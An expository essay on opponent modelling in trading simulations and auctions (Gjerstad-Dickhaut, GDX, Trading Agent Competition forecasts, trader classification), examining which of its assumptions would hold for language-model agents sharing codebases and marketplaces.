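# Opponent modelling from trading simulations to AI agents in shared deployments, and the assumptions that fail

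## What opponent modelling is and why it might carry over from markets

Opponent modelling means building a predictive model of another agent from observations of it. An agent here is anything that observes a situation and chooses actions in it, such as a chess player, a trading program or a language model with write access to a code repository. *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (Albrecht and Stone, 2018) treats such a model as a function that makes a prediction about the other agent from some part of the interaction history, such as what that agent did in earlier situations. The prediction might be the agent's next action, its class of behaviour, its goals or its beliefs. The word "opponent" comes from chess and other competitive games, where much of the early work took place, but the other agent need not be hostile. *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (Hernandez-Leal,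 Kaisers and colleagues, 2017) uses the word for any other agent, including teammates.

Classical chess programs planned against an opponent who always finds the most damaging reply. Real players have blind spots, and a program that models them can do better than one that assumes perfect play. Opponent modelling offers the same kind of gain in trading. Some simulated traders use recent orders to estimate how likely someone is to accept a given price. *On the Importance of Opponent Modeling in Auction Markets* (Mahfouz, Filos et al., 2019) presents a bidder that learns its rivals' habits in repeated sealed-bid auctions.

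AI agents built on language models can now share a server, a codebase, a marketplace or a message board, and each might gain by predicting the others. Research on this has begun. *SOM* (2026) proposes a method of opponent modelling for such agents, and *Beyond Successful Play* (2026) is about diagnosing opponent modelling in language models. Whether the method used in markets carries over depends on whether its assumptions still hold in these settings.

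### Best response in an environment that changes

The usual formal setting is a Markov game. It has a set of states $S$ and $N$ agents, and agent $i$ has a set of actions $A_i$. At each step every agent chooses an action, a transition function $T$ gives the probability of each next state, and each agent receives a reward $r_i$. A strategy (in machine learning, a policy) $\pi_i$ is a rule that gives agent $i$'s action, or the probability of each action, for every situation it may observe. Agent $i$'s expected return $U_i$ is the sum of rewards it can expect over time, usually with less weight on later ones. This return depends on everybody's strategy. Writing $\pi_{-i}$ for the strategies of all agents except $i$, Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer (2024), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, define the best responses of agent $i$ as

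$$BR_i(\pi_{-i}) = \arg\max_{\pi_i} U_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}).$$

A best response is a strategy that earns the most against a given set of strategies for the other players. An opponent modeller does not know those strategies, $\pi_{-i}$, so it estimates them as $\hat{\pi}_{-i}$ and plays a best response to the estimate. Modelling the opponent may gain nothing. For example, every strategy is a best response against someone who plays rock-paper-scissors completely at random.

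A learner can also skip the estimate and treat the other agents as part of its surroundings. Mahfouz and colleagues call this implicit modelling. The surroundings of such a learner then follow the rule

$$T_i(s' \mid s, a_i) = \sum_{a_{-i}} T(s' \mid s, a_i, a_{-i}) \prod_{j \neq i} \pi_j(a_j \mid s),$$

where $s$ is the current state, $s'$ the next one and $a_{-i}$ a combination of the others' actions. The true rules of the game, $T$, stay put. But the others' strategies sit inside the formula, so whenever one of them changes, the learner's environment changes with it. (The product sign also assumes that the others choose independently of one another, given the state.)

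Rock-paper-scissors shows the effect. A win counts 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0. Suppose the other player throws rock six times in ten, and paper and scissors twice each. Paper then earns 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4 a round on average, and rock earns nothing. A learner that only tracks the average reward of each of its own moves soon settles on paper. After it has played paper a hundred times, the other player switches to throwing scissors six times in ten, and rock and paper twice each. Paper now loses 0.4 a round on average, though the rules haven't changed. Because the learner's average still includes the earlier rounds, it takes about a hundred more for paper's average to fall to zero, level with rock.

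A learner that counts the other player's throws recovers sooner. Because it knows the rules, each scissors it sees both lowers its estimate of how well paper will do and raises its estimate for rock, and it switches to rock after about fifty rounds. If it counts only the last ten throws, it switches after a handful of rounds, but its estimate is noisier.

When both players learn, even a model that counts past moves has trouble predicting the next one. Albrecht and colleagues give an example using fictitious play, a method from 1951 in which each player plays the best response to the other's past frequencies. Both players open with rock. In round two, each expects rock and plays paper, so both predictions are wrong. They continue with paper through round four, play scissors from round five to round nine, and return to rock in round ten. Over hundreds of rounds, the frequency of each move settles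 at a third, but the model may be badly out of date for any single round. Hernandez-Leal and colleagues describe this as a moving target, because each agent is learning to respond to another agent that is also learning to respond to it.

Counting throws is the simplest member of a large family of methods. For the purposes of transfer, four of the groups in Albrecht and Stone's survey matter most:

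- Policy reconstruction fits a rule to the other agent's past actions; it can represent almost any agent, but may need many observations.
- Type-based reasoning starts from a list of types, meaning candidate kinds of agent with known behaviour, and shifts belief towards those that predicted the observed actions.
- Plan recognition infers the goal behind a run of actions, and mostly assumes that the observed agent is unaware of the observer.
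- Recursive reasoning simulates the other agent's own reasoning about the modeller ("I think that you think that I think"), down to some fixed depth.

The survey also covers classifiers that put an agent into a category, graphical models of how an agent decides, and models of whole groups. Type-based reasoning is the quick method, since a few observations can be enough when the agent's true type is on the list. But if the true type is missing, the probabilities on the listed types still add up to one, and nothing in them shows that the list is wrong.

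### Order books and simulated traders

Most of the trading research concerns the continuous double auction, a market such as NASDAQ or the New York Stock Exchange in which buyers and sellers may post or accept prices at any moment. The exchange keeps a limit order book, the public list of unfilled orders, sorted by price and then by time. A limit order sets the worst price its owner will accept, and waits in the book if nobody meets it. A market order trades immediately at the best price on offer.

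Suppose the order book holds two offers to sell at 10.02, one for 100 shares and a later one for 50, while the best bid is 10.00. A market order to buy 120 shares takes all of the older offer and 20 shares of the newer one, leaving 30. A limit order to buy at 10.01 matches no offer and becomes the new best bid. Everyone can see these changes, but the book usually doesn't show who placed the orders. Some simulations copy this feature. *Financial Market as a Self-Organized Ecosystem* (2026), for example, uses a central book with anonymous prices and volumes.

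Experiments on real markets are difficult because nobody can place a large order, then rerun the same morning without it. *ABIDES* (Byrd, Hybinette and Balch, 2019) describes a simulator of the same name, built to allow such experiments. One program acts as the exchange and others act as traders, and they communicate only through messages, which can arrive with realistic delays. Most of the traders are background agents, which have fixed, programmed behaviour and place orders that an experimental trader can trade against.

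The background agent in *ABIDES* follows a simple routine. It wakes at intervals, cancels its unfilled orders and requests the last price. It then uses a noisy reading of the real historical price to update its estimate of the share's value, and places a limit order on the side that would profit if the market moved towards that estimate. Other studies use different trading rules. For example, the retail traders in *Similarity metrics for Different Market Scenarios in Abides* (2021) place one market order a day.

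Background agents react to a large order, but only by following a fixed programmed rule. When Byrd and colleagues added one trader who placed a single large buy order among 100 background agents, the price rose and the effect lasted well beyond the order. The larger the order, the less the buyer tended to earn per share. The background agents did not detect that a large buyer had arrived and change how they traded.

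This simplifies the learner's task. *ABIDES-Gym* (Amrouni, Moulin and colleagues, 2021) puts a single learning trader into the simulator and treats all the other traders as part of its environment. Once a minute the learner buys, sells or holds, based on its holdings, recent price changes and a few figures from the order book. Its reward is the change in the value of its cash and shares. Because the other traders are fixed programs, the implicit approach faces an environment whose rules don't change. Newer simulators let several agents learn together. In *Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Market Making on Prediction-Market Order Books* (2026), the learners share one order book, so each faces others that change. But the rest of the order flow is recorded, so those orders stay the same whatever the learners do.

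### The argument for transfer

In a shared deployment, several AI agents, often with different operators and instructions, act on the same resources. Most of these agents are language models inside a scaffold, the program that gives a model its tools, memory and control logic.

In a shared code repository, one agent might be fixing a bug in the payment code while a second renames functions throughout the project and a third rewrites the tests. Each can read the history of changes. If the first agent could predict that the second will reach the payment code within the hour, it could finish early or wait to avoid conflicting edits. In an online marketplace, one agent might be buying a used bicycle for its owner while several others are selling. The buyer might use how fast a seller cut its prices last week to estimate how far that seller will come down.

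Both cases fit the definition of a Markov game as well as a stock market does. The repository or the list of offers is the state, edits or bids are the actions, and each agent's reward depends on what the others do. The argument for transfer is that simulated traders can profit by modelling other traders and playing a best response to the model, so AI agents in shared deployments, which have the same structure, should profit in the same way. This conclusion also requires seven premises about the agents.

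1. The modeller can see the other agent's actions and can tell whose they are.
2. The other agent's strategy lasts long enough for the modeller to learn it and then make use of it.
3. Modelling and answering the other agent does not change it in ways that the model omits.
4. The other agent is of a kind that the model allows for.
5. The modeller knows the other agent's goals well enough for best response to be the right reply.
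6. Nobody staged the evidence; the other agent's past behaviour was not a show put on to mislead the observer.
7. The agents' behaviour and their errors are largely independent, so that the modeller can predict them one at a time and one agent's mistake does not imply the same mistake everywhere.

Opponent modelling researchers know most of these assumptions well. Albrecht and Stone sort the literature by similar ones: whether the other agent's behaviour is fixed, whether several agents choose independently, whether their goals agree, and how much the modeller can observe. They have no heading for staged evidence.

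The fifth premise matters for choosing a reply, which depends on goals. A method that only predicts actions can work without any knowledge of goals, as counting throws does. Taking the most for oneself is sensible against a rival but may be a poor way to treat a colleague whose work one needs tomorrow. Even trading is a mixed-motive interaction, in which interests partly agree and partly conflict, because buyer and seller both want a deal but disagree about the price.

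A market simulation with background agents supplies most of the seven premises by construction. Real markets supply fewer.

| Premise | Simulation with background agents | Real market |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Visible, attributed actions | Holds for the experimenter, whose logs name every trader; a simulated trader may see no names | Half holds: orders are visible, names usually are not |
| 2. Lasting strategy | Holds: the programs are fixed | No guarantee: firms revise their methods |
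| 3. No unmodelled reaction | Holds: background agents respond to the market by a fixed rule | Roughly holds for a trader too small to move the price or attract notice |
| 4. Known kind | Holds if the model includes the kinds that the experimenter wrote | Partly holds: some kinds are familiar, but no list is complete |
| 5. Known goals | Holds: the experimenter sets the reward, usually money | Largely holds: profit is the common aim, though some trade to reduce risk |
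| 6. No staging | Holds unless the experimenter adds a manipulator | Partly holds: some traders place orders they mean to cancel |
| 7. Independence | Largely holds: agents draw separate random numbers, though they may watch the same price | Partly holds: firms decide separately but read the same news |

The two columns differ most on identity. According to Mahfouz and colleagues, only exchanges and regulators have order records that identify the traders, and market participants get an anonymous stream at best. The group therefore used *ABIDES* to generate labelled orders for its work on order books. A model trained on such orders may be very good at telling simulated traders apart, but its score is evidence of how well the method works under the experimenter's assumptions, not of how often those assumptions hold elsewhere.

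The same caution would apply to a simulated code repository, which would not be hard to build. Byrd and colleagues note that the core of their simulator is not specific to finance and would suit other simulations of the same type. Someone could replace the exchange with a repository and the background traders with scripted coding agents. These agents would have fixed strategies, known kinds and known goals, because their programmer wrote them that way.

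## How trading agents infer and answer other traders' strategies

Many trading agents estimate how the market as a whole will respond to an offer, then make the offer that the estimate predicts will earn the most. This is a best response to a single model of all the other traders. Other agents forecast the price that everyone's bids will produce. A few fit a separate model to each rival, which requires much more detailed data.

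### Estimating the chance of a sale

*Price Formation in Double Auctions* (Gjerstad and Dickhaut, 1995) describes a trader that models a continuous double auction as a whole. It learns from public offers without using the identity of whoever made them, and it has no beliefs about anyone's costs or strategy. Gjerstad and Dickhaut wanted to explain a result from laboratory markets, where people trade with private costs and valuations that the experimenter gives them. Prices there soon settle within a few cents of the equilibrium price, at which supply equals demand, although none of the traders knows the supply or the demand. In one earlier theory, traders made random offers and prices never settled. Another assumed that all traders know how the others bid, which is far more than people in an experiment know.

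Take a seller that has to choose an ask, the price at which it offers one unit. The obvious estimate of the chance that an ask of 62 succeeds is the fraction of earlier asks at 62 that buyers took. But there may have been only one or two of those. The method gets more out of the record by assuming that buyers prefer lower prices. If a buyer took an ask of 65, an ask of 62 would have sold too. If a buyer bid 63, that buyer would have paid 62. And if nobody took an ask of 60, nobody would have taken 62 either. The estimated chance that an ask of $a$ succeeds is then

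$$\hat{p}(a) = \frac{A(a) + B(a)}{A(a) + B(a) + R(a)},$$

where $A(a)$ is the number of accepted asks at $a$ or above, $B(a)$ the number of bids at $a$ or above, and $R(a)$ the number of rejected asks at $a$ or below. A seller whose unit cost $c$ picks the ask with the highest expected gain, $(a - c)\,\hat{p}(a)$. Buyers use the same reasoning in reverse.

Phelps gives this form of the estimate in *Evolutionary Mechanism Design* (2007). The 1995 version counts only bids that a seller accepted. Counting the other bids too makes sense because a buyer who bids 63 is willing to pay 63, whether or not a seller agrees.

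For example, suppose the seller's cost is 50. Buyers have accepted asks of 60, 62 and 65, rejected asks of 64, 68 and 70, and made bids of 55, 58 and 61.

| Ask | Accepted asks at or above | Bids at or above | Rejected asks at or below | Chance of a sale | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 10 |
| 62 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 12 |
| 64 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 7 |
| 65 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 7.5 |
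| 68 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 70 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The best of these asks is 62, but one more observation can change that. If an ask of 61 goes unsold, the estimated chance of selling at 62 falls to two thirds and the expected gain to 8. The estimated chance at 60 is still 1, so 60 becomes the best ask.

The table covers only prices at which somebody has already made an ask. Before that last rejection, the formula would have given an ask of 63 a chance of 1 of selling and an expected gain of 13, more than for an ask of 62, but only because nobody had yet tried and failed to sell at 63. In the 1995 model, the estimate exists only at prices in the record. The trader finds the best of these prices and then draws its actual ask at random from an interval around it, so it does try new prices.

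Gjerstad and Dickhaut also tried joining the recorded points with straight lines. In the example, this would give a price of 63 a 0.75 chance of being accepted and an expected gain of 9.75. But the simulated traders then explored too few new prices, and the market price was unstable. Phelps uses smooth curves between the points.

The trader uses only the offers that led up to the last few trades. Because this memory is measured in trades, it can include old offers when the market is quiet. A shorter memory is noisier but more up to date. Gjerstad and Dickhaut set the length to five trades and found little difference between three and eight. To see how the traders coped with change, the experimenters raised every cost and valuation by 50 cents after five trading periods, which moved the equilibrium price from \$2.35 to \$2.85. Trades were taking place near the new price by the end of the second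 period after the change.

When supply and demand stayed the same, prices in the simulations settled about as close to equilibrium as they do among people. Over the last two of nine periods, trades were on average about 3 cents from equilibrium in 100 simulations and about 2 cents away in seven laboratory markets. With random traders the gap was 21 cents. Each simulated trader assumed that its own offers didn't affect the chances of acceptance, even though the others were updating their estimates from those offers. Prices settled anyway, so in this market at least, a model that ignores other traders' reactions can be good enough to trade on.

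### Planning beyond the next offer

The original trader maximises its expected gain from the next offer alone, so it may sell too cheaply when it will have other chances. If the seller in the table had two chances to make an ask, and its estimates stayed the same, it could ask 65 first. Half the time it would sell and gain 15; otherwise it would ask 62 and gain 12. Its average gain would be 13.5, compared with 12 if it asked 62 straight away.

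Tesauro and Bredin (2001), in *Strategic Sequential Bidding in Auctions using Dynamic Programming*, built this kind of planning into the Gjerstad-Dickhaut trader. Later researchers call the result GDX. Dynamic programming works backwards from the last chance to trade. With a single unit to sell, the value $V_n$ of having $n$ chances left is

$$V_n = \max_a \left[\hat{p}_n(a)(a - c) + (1 - \hat{p}_n(a))\,\gamma V_{n-1}\right],$$

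where $V_0 = 0$, $\hat{p}_n(a)$ is the chance of selling at $a$ with $n$ chances left, and the discount parameter $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much later profit counts. In the example, asking 65 first is worth $7.5 + 6\gamma$. That beats 12 only if $\gamma$ is above 0.75, so an impatient seller still asks 62.

The full method also tracks how many units the trader holds and forecasts how the chances of acceptance will change over time. It solves the whole problem again each time the trader can make an offer. In Tesauro and Bredin's simulated market, GDX behaved like the original when $\gamma$ was small and did clearly better when $\gamma$ was close to 1. GDX learns about the other traders from the same market record as the original, and most of what it adds concerns how the trader responds to them.

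In *A Comparison of Effective Trading Agents in Double Auction Markets*, Chen and Tai tested the Gjerstad-Dickhaut trader against ten other strategies, adapting all eleven to a simulated auction that runs in discrete steps. They drew 1,000 random line-ups of four buyers and four sellers, and each line-up traded for 1,000 days. The Gjerstad-Dickhaut trader earned the highest average profit, though its profits varied a lot.

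Chen and Tai then added traders that use genetic programming, a method that keeps and recombines the trading rules that have earned the most. These traders do not explicitly model other traders. With 50 rules each, they overtook the Gjerstad-Dickhaut trader, but such traders needed at least hundreds of days of practice to do well. They had that time because their opponents stayed the same throughout a simulation.

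Boadway (2003), in *Reinforcement Learning in the Continuous Double Auction and the Trading Agents Competition*, argues for model-free learners on the grounds that any model of a market needs assumptions about how the market changes, and real markets often violate them. In simulated double auctions, a learner that did not model its opponents compared well on profit with several standard strategies, including the Gjerstad-Dickhaut trader.

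I would not put much weight on any single ranking of trading strategies, because the order can change with the market. In *Exhaustive Testing of Trader-agents in Realistically Dynamic Continuous Double Auction Markets*, Cliff analysed more than 3.4 million simulated trading sessions. When supply and demand varied over time, simpler strategies routinely beat Adaptive-Aggressive, which researchers had regarded as the best available strategy.

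### Forecasting prices instead of rivals

The Trading Agent Competition was a harder test for researchers because success in one auction depended on the outcome of others. Eight agents each put together trips for eight clients. The clients differed in their preferred travel days, how much extra they would pay for the better of two hotels, and how much they valued entertainment. An agent's score was what the trips were worth to its clients minus what it spent.

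Flight prices tend to rise during the game, so buying early usually saves money. But the best days to travel depend on hotel prices, which become known only later. Each hotel has 16 rooms a night for four nights, with a separate auction for each night. The 16 highest bids win, and all the winners pay the lowest winning bid. From the fourth minute on, one hotel auction closes each minute, in random order. An agent that buys flights at the start therefore has to guess what the rooms will cost.

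The other seven agents' bids affect what an agent pays for a hotel room only through the closing price. If a room on the second night is going to cost 100, the agent can work out which trips are worth buying, regardless of whose bids produced that price. So instead of modelling seven strategies, each of which may depend on the wishes of eight clients, it can predict eight closing prices, one for each hotel and night.

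This shortcut is less exact when an agent bids for enough rooms to move the price, such as eight of the 16. Two teams therefore predicted a price that rose with the number of rooms they wanted. One of them added 15% for each additional room on the first and last nights and 25% on the two nights between.

Wellman, Reeves and colleagues (2004), in *Price Prediction in a Trading Agent Competition*, asked the teams in the 2002 contest how they had forecast prices. Of the 16 teams that replied, 13 had used explicit price predictions, and ten of these based them on prices from past games, usually an average. The University of Southampton team sorted past games into competitive, semi-competitive and non-competitive ones and gave each category its own reference prices. Its agent, SouthamptonTAC, used recent games to decide which category to expect, and it switched to the non-competitive prices for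 the last eight games of the final. This looks like type-based reasoning, except that the types describe whole games rather than single opponents.

Two teams used machine learning. One of their agents, ATTac, learned how hotel prices depended on flight prices, the order in which the auctions closed and which agents were playing. It was the only agent in the contest that used its rivals' identities, though all the agents in the later rounds could have.

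Walverine, the entry from Wellman's own group, needed no past games. It added the demand from its own eight clients to the average demand expected from the other 56, which it could calculate because the game's rules specify how clients' preferences vary. It then looked for prices at which demand for every hotel and night equalled 16 rooms. Starting from a guess, it raised the price wherever demand exceeded 16 and lowered it wherever demand fell short, repeating this up to 300 times. The calculation assumes that the other agents take prices as given and buy the best trips for their clients. Walverine therefore used the same model for every rival, based on the rules rather than on observed play.

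Wellman and colleagues compared the forecasts by measuring how much value an agent loses when its predictions are wrong. An agent picks the best trip for a client at the predicted prices. If a different trip would have been worth 30 more at the actual prices, the loss is 30. Averaged over clients and games, the loss from Walverine's predictions was 38.0. When the group had Walverine ignore the flight prices in each game and assume average ones, the loss rose to 47.9. Ignoring its own clients' wishes made little difference (38.6).

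The three most accurate predictors were the only ones that took flight prices into account: Walverine, the other machine-learning agent and a version of ATTac trained on the 2001 contest. Walverine and this version of ATTac were about equally accurate, even though Wellman and colleagues had switched off ATTac's use of identities for the test. A good forecast therefore did not require identities. It is hard to tell whether using them would have improved the forecast, because the 2002 version of ATTac did much worse, probably due to a bug.

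Better forecasts also went with better scores in three trials with variants of Walverine. Each one-point drop in the average loss per client from prediction errors went with about 9 to 12 more points of score, compared with the eight points expected for an agent with eight clients. But all the agents in those trials chose trips in much the same way. In the tournament, accuracy explained little of the difference between scores, and a great deal depended on what an agent did after its first forecast. Cornell University's WhiteBear had the best average score in the final, although it started every game with the same predicted prices.

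### Modelling each rival separately

Some agents model their rivals as a group, in more detail than a price gives but without modelling each one. Boadway discusses a bidding agent by Preist and colleagues that estimates how likely it is that a given number of people value an item above a given amount. To model each rival separately, an agent needs a record of who bid what.

Mahfouz and colleagues gave their bidder such a record. In their experiment, ten bidders played 50 rounds of a first-price sealed-bid auction, in which everyone submits one secret bid and the highest bidder wins and pays that bid. The auctioneer revealed all the bids after each round. Each bidder had a fixed private valuation, and the winner's reward was its valuation minus its bid.

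Eight of the bidders drew their bids at random, each from its own bell-shaped distribution, cut off at zero and at the bidder's valuation. Of the two that learned, one used the implicit approach, adjusting the average and spread of its own bids according to the rewards they brought. The other fitted a model to its rivals' past bids by maximum likelihood, choosing the distribution under which the observed bids are most probable. For example, an ordinary bell curve fitted to bids of 42, 45 and 48 has a mean of 45 and a standard deviation of about 2.4. The bidder then used the model to find a best response.

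If rivals bid independently, the chance of beating all of them is the product of the chances of beating each. Write $F_j(b)$ for the probability that rival $j$ bids below $b$. A bidder with valuation $v$ then expects to gain

$$(v - b)\prod_{j} F_j(b)$$

from a bid of $b$, and its best response is the bid that makes this as large as possible. A higher bid wins more often but leaves less to gain.

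The opponent modeller won 58.2% of the auctions, the implicit learner won 34.5%, and the eight random bidders together won the remaining 7.3%. Part of the learners' lead over the random bidders came from their valuation, which Mahfouz and colleagues made equal for both learners and higher than anyone else's. Comparing the two learners with each other is fairer, but the opponent modeller used every bid in every round while the implicit learner used only its own rewards, so the gap between them reflects the extra information as well as the modelling.

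A bidder that wins more auctions may also earn less. Suppose a bidder values an item at 100 and faces two rivals, A and B. A is equally likely to bid any amount from 0 to 80, and B any amount from 0 to 40. A bid of 80 always wins and gains 20. A bid of 50 always beats B and beats A five times in eight, so it gains 50 × 0.625 = 31.25 on average. This is the best response, although it loses three auctions in eight. Mahfouz and colleagues report how many auctions each kind of bidder won but not what it earned, so the opponent modeller may have earned the most or may have won so often by paying too much.

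The rivals were also easy to learn. Eight of the nine drew their bids from fixed distributions, and only the implicit learner could react to other bidders. The experiment is good evidence that an explicit model helps a bidder win when nearly all its rivals are stationary and every bid becomes public, but much weaker evidence about auctions in which all the bidders learn.

The product in the formula is the probability that the highest rival bid is below $b$. A bidder could estimate that probability from the highest rival bid in each round, without knowing who made it, so here too a single price can stand in for the rivals. Modelling each rival separately makes better use of the data, because 50 rounds supply 450 rival bids but only 50 highest ones.

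Separate models also help when the set of bidders changes. If A leaves the auction, a bidder with separate models can drop A from the product immediately. Its best bid falls from 50 to 40, which always beats B and gains 60. A bidder who knows only the past highest bids will keep bidding 50 for a while and gain 50. This advantage could matter more in a shared deployment than in a hotel auction if operators start and stop their agents from day to day.

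### What each method needs as input

| Method | What it must see of the others | What else it needs | Names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gjerstad-Dickhaut trader | Recent asks and bids, and which of them led to trades | Its own cost or valuation | No |
| GDX | The same | Its holdings, the time left to trade and a forecast of how the market will change | No |
| Averages of past prices | Closing prices from earlier games | Enough similar games | No |
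| ATTac's learned forecast | Closing prices from earlier games | Flight prices and closing times from the same games | Optional |
| Walverine's calculation | Nothing of their past behaviour | The rules, the likely wishes of all clients and current flight prices | No |
| Sealed-bid opponent modeller | Every bid, including the losing ones | Its own valuation | Yes, to model rivals separately |

The data in the second column are not always public. For example, Mahfouz and colleagues describe dealers who quote prices at a client's request. A dealer learns whether its own offer won but doesn't see the other dealers' offers. In order books, researchers have tried to infer the type of trader from the anonymous orders.

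Among shared deployments, an online marketplace comes closest to these conditions. An agent selling a bicycle there could use the Gjerstad-Dickhaut estimate unchanged if the site shows failed offers as well as sales. A code repository usually records an author for every change, but its changes have no price, and the method relies on price to learn from so few offers. The seller with a cost of 50 could judge six different asks from nine past offers because any buyer who would pay 65 would also pay 62. But a reviewer who rejects a change to the payment code may still accept a change to the tests.

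## What one agent can see of another's actions

The first premise of the argument for transfer is that the modeller can see the other agent's actions and tell whose they are. But an observer may not know what the agent did, what situation it was in, which agent it was, or whether two actions came from the same agent.

A strategy is a rule for acting in different situations, so inferring an agent's strategy from its actions requires knowing the situations it acted in. Suppose a dealer cuts its selling price. It may always undercut its rivals, or it may just hold more stock today than it wants. A rival who can't see the dealer's stock can't tell which explanation is right, although the two lead to different predictions for tomorrow.

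An observer can link an agent's actions to each other without knowing its name. If an exchange gave every trader a permanent number, anyone could study the habits of trader 17, and a name would help only someone who knew the trader from elsewhere. Polymarket, where people bet on future events, comes close to this. Its traders are anonymous, but Ni, Liu and colleagues (2026) could still group the recorded trades by trader in *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds*. Offers that no one has yet accepted are harder to follow. Polymarket publishes changes to its order book but not the individual orders, so Lejmi (2026) had to infer them in *Cooperative Multi-Agent Market Making on Prediction-Market Order Books*.

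### Recognising traders from anonymous orders

On a stock exchange, every order has the same format: buy or sell, a price, a size and a time. Traders with the most detailed public data also see each change and cancellation. The action is therefore mostly visible, though an iceberg order shows only part of its size. Everyone sees the same order book, but a trader's holdings, instructions and private information are hidden. The data also omit names and do not show which orders came from the same trader.

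A simple strategy can be hard to spot when observers can't tell which orders came from the same trader. Suppose a fund wants to buy 6,000 shares within an hour and splits the purchase into 12 orders of 500, one every five minutes. Anyone who saw the first four together could predict the fifth, but those four are hard to pick out among hundreds of other orders.

In the same 2019 work as their sealed-bid auction, Mahfouz and colleagues tested how much a single order reveals. They used *ABIDES* to simulate one trading day, adding four kinds of trader to historical orders for IBM shares. Market makers offer to buy and sell at the same time and earn the gap between the two prices. Liquidity consumers trade against offers already in the book. Momentum traders expect a price movement to continue, and mean-reversion traders expect it to reverse.

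Mahfouz and colleagues took 20,000 examples from this day, 5,000 for each kind of trader. Each example paired an order with the state of the book just before it, including the two best prices on each side and a few recent prices. They trained a small neural network on some of the examples and used it to classify the trader behind each of the others. It was right 88% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. It was worst at distinguishing momentum traders from mean-reversion traders, which they expected because the examples contained so little history.

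Some kinds of trader place many more orders than others, and the group discarded the excess so that each kind had the same number. The classifier could be much less useful for finding a rare kind in the full stream of orders. Suppose it recognises 88% of that kind's orders and gives the same label to 4% of everyone else's orders. If the rare kind places 100 of every 10,000 orders, the classifier labels 88 of them correctly and mislabels 396 orders from other traders. Fewer than one in five of the orders with that label would come from the rare kind.

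In a later experiment, reported in *Learning to Classify and Imitate Trading Agents in Continuous Double Auction Markets*, Mahfouz, Balch and colleagues (2021) trained a larger network on three simulated days and tested it on the next two. They measured success by the F-score, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if the classifier finds most of the orders from a given kind of agent and is usually right when it assigns that label. The F-score was 0.75 for market makers, 0.71 for market takers (who split up large orders), 0.65 for background agents and 0.61 for directional traders, a category that combined momentum and mean-reversion traders. AdaBoost, a standard method, scored slightly higher on every kind except market makers.

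The score for directional traders was probably low because the network lacked most of the information they were responding to. These traders compare the average price over the last 20 minutes with the average over the last 50, but the network was given only the current order book and one order.

In both experiments the simulator supplied the correct labels, but a trader on a real exchange would have none to train on. Even an exchange that knows every customer's name may not know each customer's strategy.

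Wilinski, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Classifying and Clustering Trading Agents*, studied the case where the observer can link every order to its trader. They simulated 1,590 traders of 15 kinds and described each trader by statistics such as the share of its orders that it cancelled. A trained classifier labelled 99% of new traders correctly with 18 statistics, and 85% with only the nine used in earlier research. Labelling every trader a noise trader, one who trades at random, would have been correct for 67%.

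Fundamentalists trade on an estimate of what the share is really worth, which the other traders can't see. They were the hardest traders to recognise in every version of the test, even though the observer had a complete record of each trader's orders. With the nine statistics, one of the two classifiers recognised none of them.

Wilinski and colleagues also grouped similar traders without using labels. Sorting them into nine groups gave an accuracy of 94% with 18 statistics and 74% with nine statistics. But they calculated these figures by naming each group after its most common kind of trader, which a real observer would not know. With 15 groups, the true number of kinds, accuracy with 18 statistics fell to 75%. *ClusterLOB* (2025) applies a similar method to order-level market data and interprets the three resulting groups as directional, opportunistic and market-making traders. This interpretation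 is difficult to check without true labels.

### Learning a rival's prices from wins and losses

A trader can sometimes learn what it needs to know about a rival without ever seeing the rival's actions. In *Reinforcement Learning for Market Making in a Multi-agent Dealer Market*, Ganesh, Vadori and colleagues (2019) simulated a market in which investors trade directly with dealers. A dealer knows its own trades and holdings, the total volume and the prices on a public exchange, but not the prices other dealers quote.

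Each dealer charges a markup over the midpoint of the exchange's prices. If the exchange's own markup is 1, a dealer's is $1+\varepsilon$, so $\varepsilon = -0.25$ means a markup a quarter smaller. Investors choose the cheapest dealer. With one rival, and ignoring ties, the expected profit per order is therefore

$$(1+\varepsilon)\,(1-F(\varepsilon)),$$

where $F(\varepsilon)$ is the probability that the rival quotes $\varepsilon$ or less.

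Suppose the rival is equally likely to quote any $\varepsilon$ from −1 to 1. A quote of 0.2 wins 40% of the time and earns 1.2 × 0.4 = 0.48 on average. A quote of −0.2 wins 60% of the time and also earns 0.48. The best quote is 0, which earns 0.5. A dealer can find the best quote without seeing the rival's prices, because the share of orders it wins at a given quote estimates $1-F$ at that quote, and the formula uses no other information about the rival.

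The learner in the experiment adjusted its quotes by reinforcement learning, without calculating $F$. Ganesh and colleagues compared the result with the theoretical best quote.

| Rival's quote $\varepsilon$ | Best quote in theory | Learner's average quote |
|---|---|---|
| Always −0.5 | Just below −0.5 | −0.60 |
| Always 0 | Just below 0 | −0.22 |
| Random, from −0.5 to 0.5 | −0.25 | −0.20 |
| Random, from −1 to 1 | 0 | −0.03 |

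The learner came close to the best quote against both random rivals. Against the two fixed ones it undercut by more than it needed to, giving up about a fifth of the possible markup. Its quotes varied from round to round, so it may have needed some margin to stay below the rival most of the time.

This worked because the learner could tell from a win or a loss whether the rival's price was above or below its own, and price is all that investors in such a market care about. With several rivals, it would learn the same about the lowest rival price. The simulated market makers in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Market Making* (Wang, Ventre and Polukarov, 2025) also cannot see each other's actions. They observe only the price, the time and their own holdings and cash.

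When a coding agent's change fails to merge with a colleague's, the agent learns only that the two changes conflict somewhere. Any of thousands of changes by the colleague could have caused the conflict.

### What a shared deployment reveals

Language-model agents rarely act in a standard format. A command on a server can be almost any line of text, and a change to a codebase may affect one line or a hundred files. Often an agent sees only an effect, such as a file with new contents or a process that has stopped. The process may have crashed by itself, so the agent may not know whether anyone acted. According to the survey *Code as Agent Harness* (2026), most systems in which several agents write code let them share only the current files.

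Other deployments reveal far more than an order book does. A repository's history usually records who made each change, when they made it, and a short explanation. Agents may also send messages about what they plan to do next, which stock traders have little reason to do.

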